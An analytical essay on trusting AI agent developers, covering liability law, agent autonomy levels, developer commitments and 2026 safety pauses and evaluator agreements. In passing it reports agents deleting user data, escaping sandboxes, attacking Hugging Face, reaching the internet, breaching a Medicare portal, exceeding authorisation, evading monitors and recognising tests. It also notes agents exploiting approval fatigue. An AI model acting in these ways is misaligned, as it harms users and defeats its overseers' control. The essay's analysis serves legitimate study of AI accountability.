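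Whether the defence would succeed for "Wedding 2" depends on how the court described the defect. If the defect is that the agent sometimes deletes files it should keep, developers have known about such failures since at least 2025, when Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The developer has a better chance of arguing that no existing method would have found the defect if the court defines it more narrowly, as a tendency to judge folders by their names in rare circumstances. The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour favours the broader description, but courts have not settled the point. Member states can also remove the defence under certain conditions, so the outcome may differ between countries.

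Even without this defence, the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

| What a defective agent does | Does the Directive give a right to compensation? |
|---|---|
| Injures someone | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Deletes private photographs that have no backup | Yes, for material losses, such as the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes private files that the owner can download again at no cost | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
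| Deletes files that the owner also uses for work | No |
| Deletes a company's files | No, because only natural persons can claim |
| Sends someone's savings to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Publishes private photographs | No, though data protection law may apply |

If nobody can recover the wedding photographs, most of the owner's loss is sentimental, and she will receive money for that only if her country's law allows it. People may also be unable to get back money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, and that the Directive does not change this.

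The Directive would also have done little for the victims of the incidents in 2025 and 2026. It does not cover the loss of business data, which is what Lemkin lost, and it compensates only natural persons, which excludes Hugging Face. OpenAI never marketed the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

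People outside these rules must rely on other national laws, under which they may have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in those laws but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

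### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm alleged in the lawsuit. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

The law does not make developers liable without fault. According to ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, a defendant can still raise any other defence, present evidence about what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, and argue that other people were partly at fault. People in California are already responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill.

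In a negligence case over the deletion of "Wedding 2", AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent had acted by itself, which is the evasion Lewis and colleagues object to. The developer could still argue that no careful company would have foreseen the deletion, and that the customer should have kept a backup. If the court accepted that the deletion was unforeseeable, the customer might well receive nothing. Someone harmed by behaviour that really was unforeseeable still faces the problem Matthias described, that nobody can fairly be held responsible.

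Its practical effect may be modest, since the law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the excuse anyway. But its wording is not limited to particular kinds of damage. A business that lost its database could use it, though it would have no claim under the European Directive.

### Compensation and trust

A customer protected by the European rules has good reason to be less afraid of using an agent, because someone will probably have to compensate her if it injures her or destroys her private files. But she would have the same reason if she thought scoundrels ran the developer. Like the sexist employer's staff in Potter's example, she would be relying on fear of the courts rather than trusting anyone.

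Fear of lawsuits also gives developers only a limited motive to take precautions. Suppose each of the two monthly victims receives €2,000. The developer pays €4,000 a month for two million clean-ups, or a fifth of a cent each. A precaution costing one cent per clean-up would come to €20,000 a month, so a company that cared only about money would leave the agent as it was and pay the claims. Even after being compensated, a customer who had trusted the company to look after her files would still have a complaint.

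Answering for harm can involve more than payment. A developer might find the deletion in its own records, tell the customer before she noticed, admit what it could not explain and spend more on recovering the photographs than any court would have ordered. It would then be responding to her dependence on it, and Pepijn Al thinks this responsiveness makes trust worth having. She can trust a company to behave like this, and it can betray her by keeping quiet, even if it did not foresee the deletion.

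Holding a developer answerable for behaviour it did not foresee can therefore support trust in what it will do after something goes wrong. Liability rules add some assurance of compensation, whether or not the customer trusts the developer. Neither gives her much reason to expect that the agent will leave her photographs alone, so if she cannot bear to lose them, it would be wise to copy them before asking the agent to tidy up.

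## Whether more autonomy makes developers the wrong party to trust

A developer can owe an apology for something none of its staff chose. This raises a doubt about proxy trust that stricter laws would not remove. If an AI agent made the decision itself, it may have been a mistake to trust the developer about that decision.

### The argument from autonomy

Someone who counts on a music box to play the right tune can trust its maker, who chose every note. Someone who buys a parrot has much less reason to trust the pet shop about what the bird will say to guests. An argument against proxy trust treats autonomous AI as more like the parrot:

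1. Trust in a maker supports reliance on its product to the extent that the product's behaviour expresses the maker's choices.
2. As a system becomes more autonomous, it settles more of its behaviour itself and its maker settles less.
3. So the more autonomous a system is, the less trust in its maker supports reliance on it.

If the argument works, the developer of a highly autonomous system is in the same position as the pet shop, and even an honest, careful developer is the wrong party to trust about what the system will do next.

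The argument that more autonomy makes developers the wrong party to trust combines claims from different authors. Burgess writes that agents able to make their own decisions are "responsible for their own choices", whereas users fully determine what agents without that ability do. But he still holds an AI agent's owner responsible, so he does not draw the whole conclusion.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim that autonomy takes choices away from developers. It ranks systems by how much a model controls the program it is part of. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model may choose between two paths, decide how to use a tool, or decide whether to carry on with a task. At the top, it writes and runs new code. With each step up, developers write less of the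 code that determines what happens.

### One model in three roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's remaining role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent asks for them. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs permission or is stuck. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels to help companies sort their agents by risk.

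The same model can work at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues show this by giving one imaginary agent the same research task five times, with the same tools, and changing only how much it involves the user. A customer could do much the same with her email:

| Task | Her role | What she decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Operator | Whether to reply, and whether to use the draft | The wording of the draft |
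| Write and send replies | Approver | Whether the messages it shows her should go out | Which messages need a reply, what to write, and which replies to show her |
| Run the inbox for a month | Observer | Whether to switch it off | Everything else |

Suppose her brother writes to ask whether she is coming to their aunt's funeral on Friday. The agent finds a work trip in her calendar and writes a polite refusal. If she had asked only for a draft, she would delete it. As an approver, she would see the refusal only if the agent recognised that it mattered, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents may struggle to judge this. As an observer, she would learn about it from the agent's log or from her brother.

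This scale measures independence from the user, but the argument against proxy trust requires independence from the developer. The two are easy to confuse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" without specifying which humans. Once a washing machine has locked its door, for example, its owner can do little except watch or turn it off, but the machine still follows a cycle that its engineers specified.

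When the customer hands her inbox to the agent, most of the choices she gives up were her own, such as how to answer her brother's letters. The developer's work now affects more of her life than it did when the agent only wrote drafts, so she has more reason to care whether the developer is careful. But the argument is right that the developer did not choose for her to miss the funeral.

### Long tasks

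A developer's assurances are less reliable for a long task than for a short one. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps. Its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
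| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real errors are not independent. Two agents might each get 99 per cent of steps right on average in tasks of 100 steps. One might misunderstand one task in 100 and get every step of it wrong, but do the other 99 perfectly, so 99 per cent of its tasks would succeed. The other might make exactly one mistake in every task, so it would never complete a task without a mistake. A customer who knows only the average cannot tell which agent she has.

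Errors aren't always final either. If the agent in the table's first row noticed and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent. But an agent can correct a wrong calculation more easily than it can undo an email it has already sent. Manzini and colleagues point out that an assistant may cause an accident if a long sequence includes even one action it can't perform safely.

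If the customer receives 40 messages a day, an agent that handles 99 per cent of them correctly will make about 12 mistakes a month. If all 12 are misfiled newsletters, she may not care.

More autonomy is a good reason to expect less of a developer's assurances, but it doesn't make the developer the wrong party to trust. A removal firm that breaks one plate in 100 will probably break about three of a customer's 300. The firm is still the one to trust with the plates, and to complain to if it packed them badly. The customer's trust would be unwarranted only if she expected every plate to survive.

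### What autonomy leaves to the maker

An autonomous system can be predictable. A driverless metro train runs all day without anyone at the controls, and its passengers know where it will go. Feng and colleagues note that even a fairly limited agent can work without supervision if its tasks are simple and well defined. A system can also be unpredictable without being autonomous, like a roulette wheel, which makes no decisions even though nobody can predict where the ball will land.

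Autonomy and unpredictability tend to go together in agents built on language models. Mitchell and colleagues say that these models give inconsistent results, and that the inconsistency matters more as an agent gains control, because people have programmed less of what it does. Future models could be more consistent. If a developer could make an inbox agent as dependable as a metro train, the agent's autonomy would be no reason to doubt what the developer says about it.

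Even when developers cannot predict particular acts, they make choices that affect many of them. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls designers and regulators "high-level agents" because they can control the behaviour of many systems at once. She imagines an automated rescue centre that must choose between two accidents. Its team will certainly save one person if it goes to the first, and has an even chance of saving three people or nobody if it goes to the second. Someone who faced this choice once could reasonably prefer the certain rescue. A designer who must make 100 such choices the same way would save 100 people by always choosing the certain rescue. Always taking the gamble would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

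Thoma writes about how designers should deal with risk, not whom to trust, but her example shows that an autonomous system's behaviour can still reflect its maker's choices. The inbox agent's developer did not decide to decline the funeral invitation, but it may well have decided how readily its agents send messages without asking, which across a million inboxes roughly determines how many funerals people miss as a result. As with Deep Blue, the developer might vouch for the system's general tendency without knowing what it will do in each case.

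Thoma assumes that designers can control how their systems behave. Developers of language models have less control, since training can produce tendencies nobody wanted.

Her example also shows that even if developers had full control, the policy with the best overall results might be one that a particular user would reject. A developer might find that agents save people a lot of time by seldom asking questions, but this customer would gladly have answered 100 questions to avoid missing the funeral. Thoma discusses settings that let users choose how much risk an agent takes. These would return the choice to the customer, but she would have to know about them before her brother wrote.

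Manzini and colleagues give a different reason to resist the argument. They say reliance depends on regular and predictable behaviour, which AI systems often lack, whereas uncertainty is part of trust, because people with conclusive evidence don't need to trust anyone. They conclude that we can apply the concept of trust to AI precisely because our dealings with it are so uncertain. If they are right, dealing with an unpredictable agent may require trust where reliance is no longer enough.

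But needing to trust something is no evidence that it deserves trust, and not every kind of uncertainty calls for trust. In a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, Giubilini adapts Richard Holton's example of a climber who can take hold of either a rope or a companion's hand. The climber could calculate whether the rope will hold, and he might be able to calculate whether his companion is strong enough. But he can't calculate whether she will be willing to make the effort, so he has to trust her to make it.

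Manzini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that uncertainty about AI has different sources from uncertainty about people's motives and commitments. The customer's uncertainty about whether her agent will misread a message is more like the climber's about the rope. But if she wonders whether the developer took the trouble to test for such mistakes, she is uncertain about people, and trust may be the right response.

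As agents become more autonomous, trust in their developer is a weaker reason to expect that any particular action by an agent will be right. But people at the company still decide how carefully to test an agent and how much freedom to give it. Greater autonomy therefore doesn't make them the wrong people for a customer to trust about those decisions.

### Parents, employers and owners

Parents, employers and animal owners all answer for others who act on their own. If people can still trust those responsible despite this independence, they might also be able to trust developers.

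The argument from autonomy fits how trust shifts from parents to children as they grow up. Parents answer for nearly everything a small child does, but when she is 17, a neighbour who wants her to feed his cat will care more about whether he trusts her than whether he trusts her parents. She can take over from her parents because she has become someone who can make a promise and feel ashamed of breaking it. If Ryan and Pepijn Al are right, an AI system can become more independent without becoming someone we could trust in its developer's place. Developers, unlike parents, also train several versions, choose the one they like best and send copies of it to millions of homes.

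Comparing developers to employers gives more support for trusting them. A patient can trust a hospital even though its surgeon will make decisions during the operation that no manager could foresee or even understand, so people can trust an organisation whose staff have a great deal of autonomy. But the hospital can vouch for the operation partly because it can trust the surgeon, who knows what she owes her patient, can explain her decisions and could lose her licence. A developer vouching for an AI agent has test results, but the agent's decisions are not made by someone who has accepted a duty.

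Employers can also tell a new employee in advance which decisions to leave to someone else. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a similar proposal for AI, a "delegated-autonomy boundary" that settles what people may delegate to an agent, with how much authority and under what oversight. People would have to set the boundary before the agent started work. Employers can expect an employee to know when to ask about a case the rules don't cover, but Feng and colleagues think an agent may get this wrong.

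A dog is in one way the closest comparison to an autonomous AI, because it acts on its own and nobody holds it morally responsible. A mother who lets her toddler stroke a neighbour's dog may be trusting the neighbour, who knows the dog and holds the lead. Giubilini thinks we trust pets themselves only to the extent that we see them as human-like, and observes that we would not say we trust a wild animal.

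If an AI agent is like a dog, its developer is more like the breeder than the owner, since the customer is the one who takes it home. But the customer may not be able to see what the agent is doing, and the developer, unlike a breeder, can change its behavior overnight with an update. People have also lived with dogs for thousands of years and have a fair idea of the worst one can do, while they have little experience with AI agents. An agent could also harm people in many places at once, whereas a dog can bite only those within reach.

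These comparisons show that independence alone does not rule out trusting someone else to vouch for the one who acts. But the neighbour can also trust the 17-year-old herself, the hospital can trust its surgeon, and the dog's owner can hold the lead. Someone who runs a highly autonomous AI agent may have none of these options. The agent may be too independent for its developer to vouch for, yet not the kind of thing that anyone can trust directly. This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap and Koskinen's problem about instruments that nobody understands.

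### Trusting the system for its function

One way out is to find a sense in which the agent itself can be trustworthy. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp look for one that requires more than reliability but less than good will. According to Carter's *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (2023), they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they argue that even objects can have obligations because objects have functions. A knife's function is to cut, both because its designer intended it to and because people kept making knives that cut well. When intention and history conflict, Simion and Kelp generally give priority to history. In this undemanding sense of obligation, a heart ought to pump blood and a cancer-detecting system ought to recognise tumours. The system is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to recognise them.

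Carter thinks Simion and Kelp's account works well for AI that detects tumours but not for much else. YouTube has kept its recommender system because it keeps people watching. If keeping people watching is the function that creates the relevant obligations, the system could be perfectly trustworthy while recommending conspiracy theories. Simion and Kelp could reply that only functions of representing the world accurately count. But then most AI systems would not qualify, including AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind built to write useful programs. Carter doubts that AlphaCode belongs in the same class as YouTube's recommender.

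An inbox agent's main function is to get things done, so it would have the same problem as AlphaCode. A heart ought to pump blood but doesn't owe this to anyone, and if an agent's obligation were of the same kind, it would not give the customer a complaint against the agent. The customer would still need to know something about the company, because a system's function depends partly on what a company keeps it for.

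*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* also judges agents by what they do, regardless of what goes on inside them. On this view, an agent that reliably behaves honestly serves the same purpose as an honest person. This avoids the question of whether the agent has good will, but it is hard to establish that an agent reliably behaves honestly when models can recognise tests.

Viehoff (2023) argues in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that the question is partly which concept of trust would be most useful to us. He objects that if we can trust only beings with advanced capacities, we cannot distrust machines either. Giubilini accepts this and says that tools can be unreliable but not untrustworthy. Unreliability doesn't seem to capture the problem with YouTube's recommender, though. It may be extremely reliable at keeping people watching, and that reliability gives a viewer who ends up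 believing a conspiracy theory reason to be wary of it.

Viehoff also reports a recent account by Nickel that fits autonomous agents well. On this account, trusting something means giving it discretion over a thing we value and expecting it to serve its purpose. A customer who hands over her inbox trusts the agent in this sense, but she blames its designer if it fails. People can then trust an agent more as they give it more autonomy, while still holding its developer responsible. This may be the best description of what such customers are doing, but it doesn't establish whether they are wise to do it, or whether the designer deserves the blame for a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

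### Relying without trusting

The customer could instead rely on the agent without trusting it, as the climber relies on the rope. Giubilini quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo's account of how artificial agents might choose partners. Each agent calculates the success rate of another's past actions and depends on that agent only if the rate is high enough. Giubilini doubts that this is trust, but a person could make the same calculation.

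Programmers already work with AI somewhat like this. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* cites a survey of 410 developers in which even daily users of AI tools accepted few of the tools' first suggestions. Programmers can often run the code to see whether it works.

This is harder with an inbox. Spending half a minute checking what the agent did with each of 1,200 messages would take the customer ten hours a month, which is time she had hoped to save. Checking one message in 20 would take half an hour, but she would have a 95 per cent chance of missing the one about the funeral. The agent's record would not help her much, because it would consist mostly of newsletters and appointments. Reliance without trust works best where mistakes do little harm or are easy to find, but people want autonomous agents largely so that they don't have to check.

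### Withholding autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues would avoid the difficulty by not building fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They accept that an agent becomes more helpful as it needs less guidance, but argue that the risks to people also grow as users give up control, and that the most worrying are risks to safety. For example, a stranger might hijack an agent to steal its owner's private information and use it to ruin their reputation or finances. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

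This need not mean building weaker models. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision, so in their view a developer can give a very capable agent little freedom. They propose that an outside body test each agent and issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy it is allowed. The certificate would apply only to the tools and surroundings the body had examined, so a developer might need to have the agent retested after giving it access to a new database. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for use inside a large company, similarly treats an agent's abilities as only one consideration in deciding how much it may do alone.

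Keeping people involved has drawbacks besides the time it takes. Feng and colleagues point out that people may make the results worse if the material is too complex for them to follow. People who have to approve many actions may also stop reading what they approve, and a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more freedom.

An agent may also take autonomy that nobody gave it. Feng and colleagues suggest that developing fully autonomous agents may be justified in a closed environment, where their actions can't affect the outside world. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to be such an environment. In September 2026, *Defining AI Agents* repeated a claim from the previous year that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in doing so came close to meeting Mitchell and colleagues' definition of a fully autonomous agent.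 Hugging Face employed Mitchell and her co-authors at the time of their paper. A developer can decide how much autonomy an agent should have, but it can't enforce that decision without control over the agent.

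## What trust in a developer can still rest on

A developer that cannot predict what its agent will do can still promise to test it in a certain way, switch it off under certain conditions and tell customers when something goes wrong. Its staff can keep those promises even if the agent surprises them. The strongest defence of proxy trust is therefore based on the developer's conduct rather than its foresight.

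### Commitments a developer can keep

This defence fits the account of trust by Katherine Hawley, from whom Jacovi and colleagues took their idea of a contract. Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* (2019) defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. People can fail to fulfil a commitment by neglecting it or by taking on something they were never able to do, so trustworthiness requires competence and caution as well as sincerity. Hawley's essay *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015) describes two people who are honest but not trustworthy: a "terribly nice person" who can't refuse a request and so misses her deadlines, and an overconfident man who promises more than his skills allow.

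A developer is overconfident if it sincerely promises that its agent will never send an email without permission but lacks the control to make that true. If it promises only to test the agent on 10,000 sample inboxes before selling it, its staff can keep that promise.

Unlike a good record, a promise also gives the customer grounds for complaint if the developer falls short. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who plans to eat his leftovers is relying on him, but she has no grounds for complaint if he brings less one day, unless he had promised to bring her lunch.

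Hawley regards constant hedging as a vice in its own right, although this account might seem to let a company become trustworthy by promising nothing, as some terms and conditions nearly do. In her book's chapter *Trustworthiness*, she adds that work and friendship bring "meta-commitments", or commitments to take on further commitments. A company that sells an agent to run people's inboxes has arguably committed itself to making some promises about testing it. But it is harder to say which promises than it would be for a doctor, whose profession spells out many of her duties.

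### Five promises and how to tell that they were broken

The British Academy's *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?* suggests that companies can demonstrate reliability by making implicit commitments explicit and letting others enforce them. The developer of the inbox agent might make these five:

| Kind of promise | What the developer promises | What would show the customer that it broke the promise |
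|---|---|---|
| To test | To run each new version on 10,000 sample inboxes and publish the share of messages it mishandles | A new version comes out without the figure |
| To disclose | To tell affected customers within 48 hours of learning that the agent overstepped its task | Company records show that staff knew earlier |
| To monitor | To have a second model check outgoing messages and hold back any that contain a password | She puts a made-up password in a test message, and the message goes out |
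| To withdraw | To turn off automatic sending if the agent wrongly sends more than one message in 100,000 | The published rate passes the limit, and the agent keeps sending |
| To repair | To restore anything the agent deleted in the past 30 days, or pay for its recovery | She asks for a message deleted 20 days ago and gets neither |

The promise to repair is the easiest to check, because the customer herself asks for the message. She would also notice a missing test result, but she couldn't tell if the company had run the test ten times and published the best score. An outside tester could detect that by using its own secret set of inboxes.

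Her made-up password would show whether the monitor was running, but not whether an agent could get around it. METR and Redwood Research found such a weakness, which no customer could have discovered, in OpenAI's internal systems during a 2026 pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used it to take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

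The promise to disclose a problem within 48 hours is the hardest to check, because the 48 hours begin when the company learns of the problem, and only the company knows when that was. If the 48 hours began at the incident, an outsider could check the dates, but the company could not be sure of keeping its promise, because it might not notice the incident in time. OpenAI, for example, took weeks to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Hawley's advice to promise only what a company can do may therefore leave customers with promises they can't check.

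The wording of a developer's promise matters too. A company can't break a promise to withdraw its agent "if necessary", because it decides what is necessary. If it promises only to test the agent, it can keep that promise and still sell the agent whatever the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have examined early versions of the company's models since GPT-4, and how they tested GPT-5 for deception and for undermining oversight. Such tests protect users much better if the developer says beforehand which results would stop a release.

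These promises require less foresight than a promise about the agent's behaviour, but they still require some control. For example, a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published. Even if the developer kept all five promises, the agent could decline the invitation to the funeral. Trust in the developer's conduct justifies relying on the agent only if that conduct makes the agent safe enough.

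### Metformin

In medicine, trust is sometimes justified even when nobody fully understands how a treatment works. Metformin, one of the most widely used drugs for type 2 diabetes, reduces the amount of sugar that the liver releases. Researchers still disagree about exactly how it does this, but patients have good reason to take it.

Much of that reason comes from trials. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which published its results on metformin in 1998, compared 342 overweight patients assigned to the drug with 411 assigned to conventional treatment, mainly diet. Over about ten years, the risk of death was 36 per cent lower in the metformin group. The researchers assigned the treatments at random, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen just because healthier people were taking the drug.

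Doctors also kept watching for harm after the drug went on sale. Many countries had banned a related drug, phenformin, in the 1970s because it could cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 2010, a review by Salpeter and colleagues for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, pooled 347 studies of metformin and found no cases in about 70,000 patient-years of use. By the same reasoning as for rare faults in a model, the true rate among similar patients is probably below about 4 cases per 100,000 patient-years.

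Recalls protect patients when a batch is bad. In 2020, Valisure, a private American laboratory, reported that some metformin tablets contained NDMA, which probably causes cancer. The American drug regulator ran its own tests and asked five companies to recall some of their slow-release tablets. Nobody needed to know how metformin works to find the contamination or remove the tablets from sale.

The case supports trust in conduct, but people outside the manufacturers were responsible for much of that conduct. University researchers led the British trial, a private laboratory reported the contamination, and a regulator had the power to act on it. A patient could rely on the tablets without knowing anything about the manufacturer's character.

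General AI assistants lack much of what makes this possible. Metformin tablets still contain the active molecule tested in the 1998 trial, so the result still applies to them, but an assistant may change several times a year. Doctors prescribe metformin in known doses, mostly for one disease, and know that it can be dangerous for people whose kidneys work badly, whereas no trial could cover everything that people ask an assistant to do. Unlike metformin, a model may also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

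A developer could meet some of these conditions by freezing a model and selling it for a single purpose, such as finding signs of disease in photographs of the eye. But it would have to give up the range of uses that makes a general assistant attractive.

AI developers also run and grade many of the tests of their own models. Drug companies run many of their own trials too, but a regulator examines the evidence and can block the drug's sale. Critics cited in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare letting AI companies write the rules to letting drug companies sell their products without clearance. Of the things AI lacks, independent testing is the easiest to add without making the product less useful.

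### Pauses and a shelved release

In 2026, OpenAI several times chose to slow its own work. In August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Axios reported that the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI was preparing for release. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

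Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had strengthened its sandboxes and had its strongest models attack them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the attacking agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The company said it had found no escape route that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take more effort.

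OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Conduct like this supports the defence, because the company tested a model, disliked the result and held back a product it could have sold.

OpenAI lost time and probably money through the pauses and the shelved release, so they are better evidence of its priorities than a statement would be. But OpenAI decided when to pause and what counted as enough protection. If it had broken its promise to wait until it was confident, nobody outside the company could have shown it. METR and Redwood also said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses found in their review, according to The Straits Times. The public knows that OpenAI shelved one model but can't tell whether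 the company released others after similar results.

OpenAI's September statement on safety cases could eventually make such decisions easier to judge. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has long required them from operators of nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer would still be making claims about behaviour it cannot fully predict, but critics could point to the step they doubted. A commitment not to train or release a model without an adequate case would also be a promise about the developer's own conduct, although someone would have to decide what counted as adequate.

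### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world might become less safe.

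The argument may be correct. On Hawley's account, it is also better to withdraw a commitment openly than to leave it in place and break it later. If competition made the pledge impossible to keep from the start, Anthropic's mistake was making it. But people who had chosen Anthropic partly because of the pledge lost something they had counted on. We don't usually let someone cancel a promise because it has become hard to keep, since that is when the other person most needs it. Normally, the person who received the promise has to agree.

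In August, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It deserves credit for that, but by then it had weakened the promise its customers could hold it to. Weakening that promise also makes other voluntary pledges less reliable, including those of Anthropic's competitors, because any developer could make the same argument about competition.

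### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it arranged this because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, some of which is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It can ask for narrow kinds of information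 to be removed, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic compares this to regulators placing inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of inspectors and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A bank also can't legally dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has already shown that it may withdraw a voluntary commitment. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face adds in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access must come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

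OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly promised evaluators employee-like access, so outsiders could compare the company's later agreements with that promise. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's promise. It calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

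The most detailed terms are Apollo's. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims:

- that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish its conclusions, including what it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused, so readers may learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

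These arrangements can reduce the public's dependence on what companies say about themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already begun to do so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR stated that the report left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But the companies took part voluntarily, and most of what the public knows about their pauses, repairs and internal tests still comes from them. An evaluator that depends on a developer's money or goodwill also has a reason to be lenient, and CNBC reports that nobody has settled who should pay the evaluators.

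### Whether a company can be trusted at all

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues against trusting companies the way we trust friends. He distinguishes personal trust, which rests on knowing a friend's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably because laws and technology constrain them. In a restaurant, he says, he trusts the health codes rather than the cooks. He considers it a category error to think of a company as a friend, because corporations are "precisely as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with". He expects chatbots to make this error more common, since they talk like friends but serve the companies that own them.

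Schneier wants governments to regulate the companies behind AI, for instance by making them disclose how they train their models. He assumes that people control AI systems and that a human is always responsible for what they do. The attack on Hugging Face makes the first assumption doubtful, but it doesn't weaken the case for regulation, because a law can require a company to test and report even if it can't give the company control it lacks.

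Trust in a developer's conduct requires only that the company can make a commitment and keep it. A customer shouldn't mistake a company for a friend, but she can believe that her bank has promised to return her savings without thinking the bank is fond of her.

Hawley herself doubted that we need even this idea of trust in a company. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, she compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the machine's designers and operators responsible for its accuracy without supposing that the machine vouches for anything. If a company misleads us, we can resent the people responsible even if we don't know who they are, as we resent whoever wrote graffiti on our front door. She tentatively concludes that reliability is all we need from groups, partly because we can require our institutions, or at least our public ones, to be reliable.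 This is less reassuring when the group is a private AI company whose promises are voluntary.

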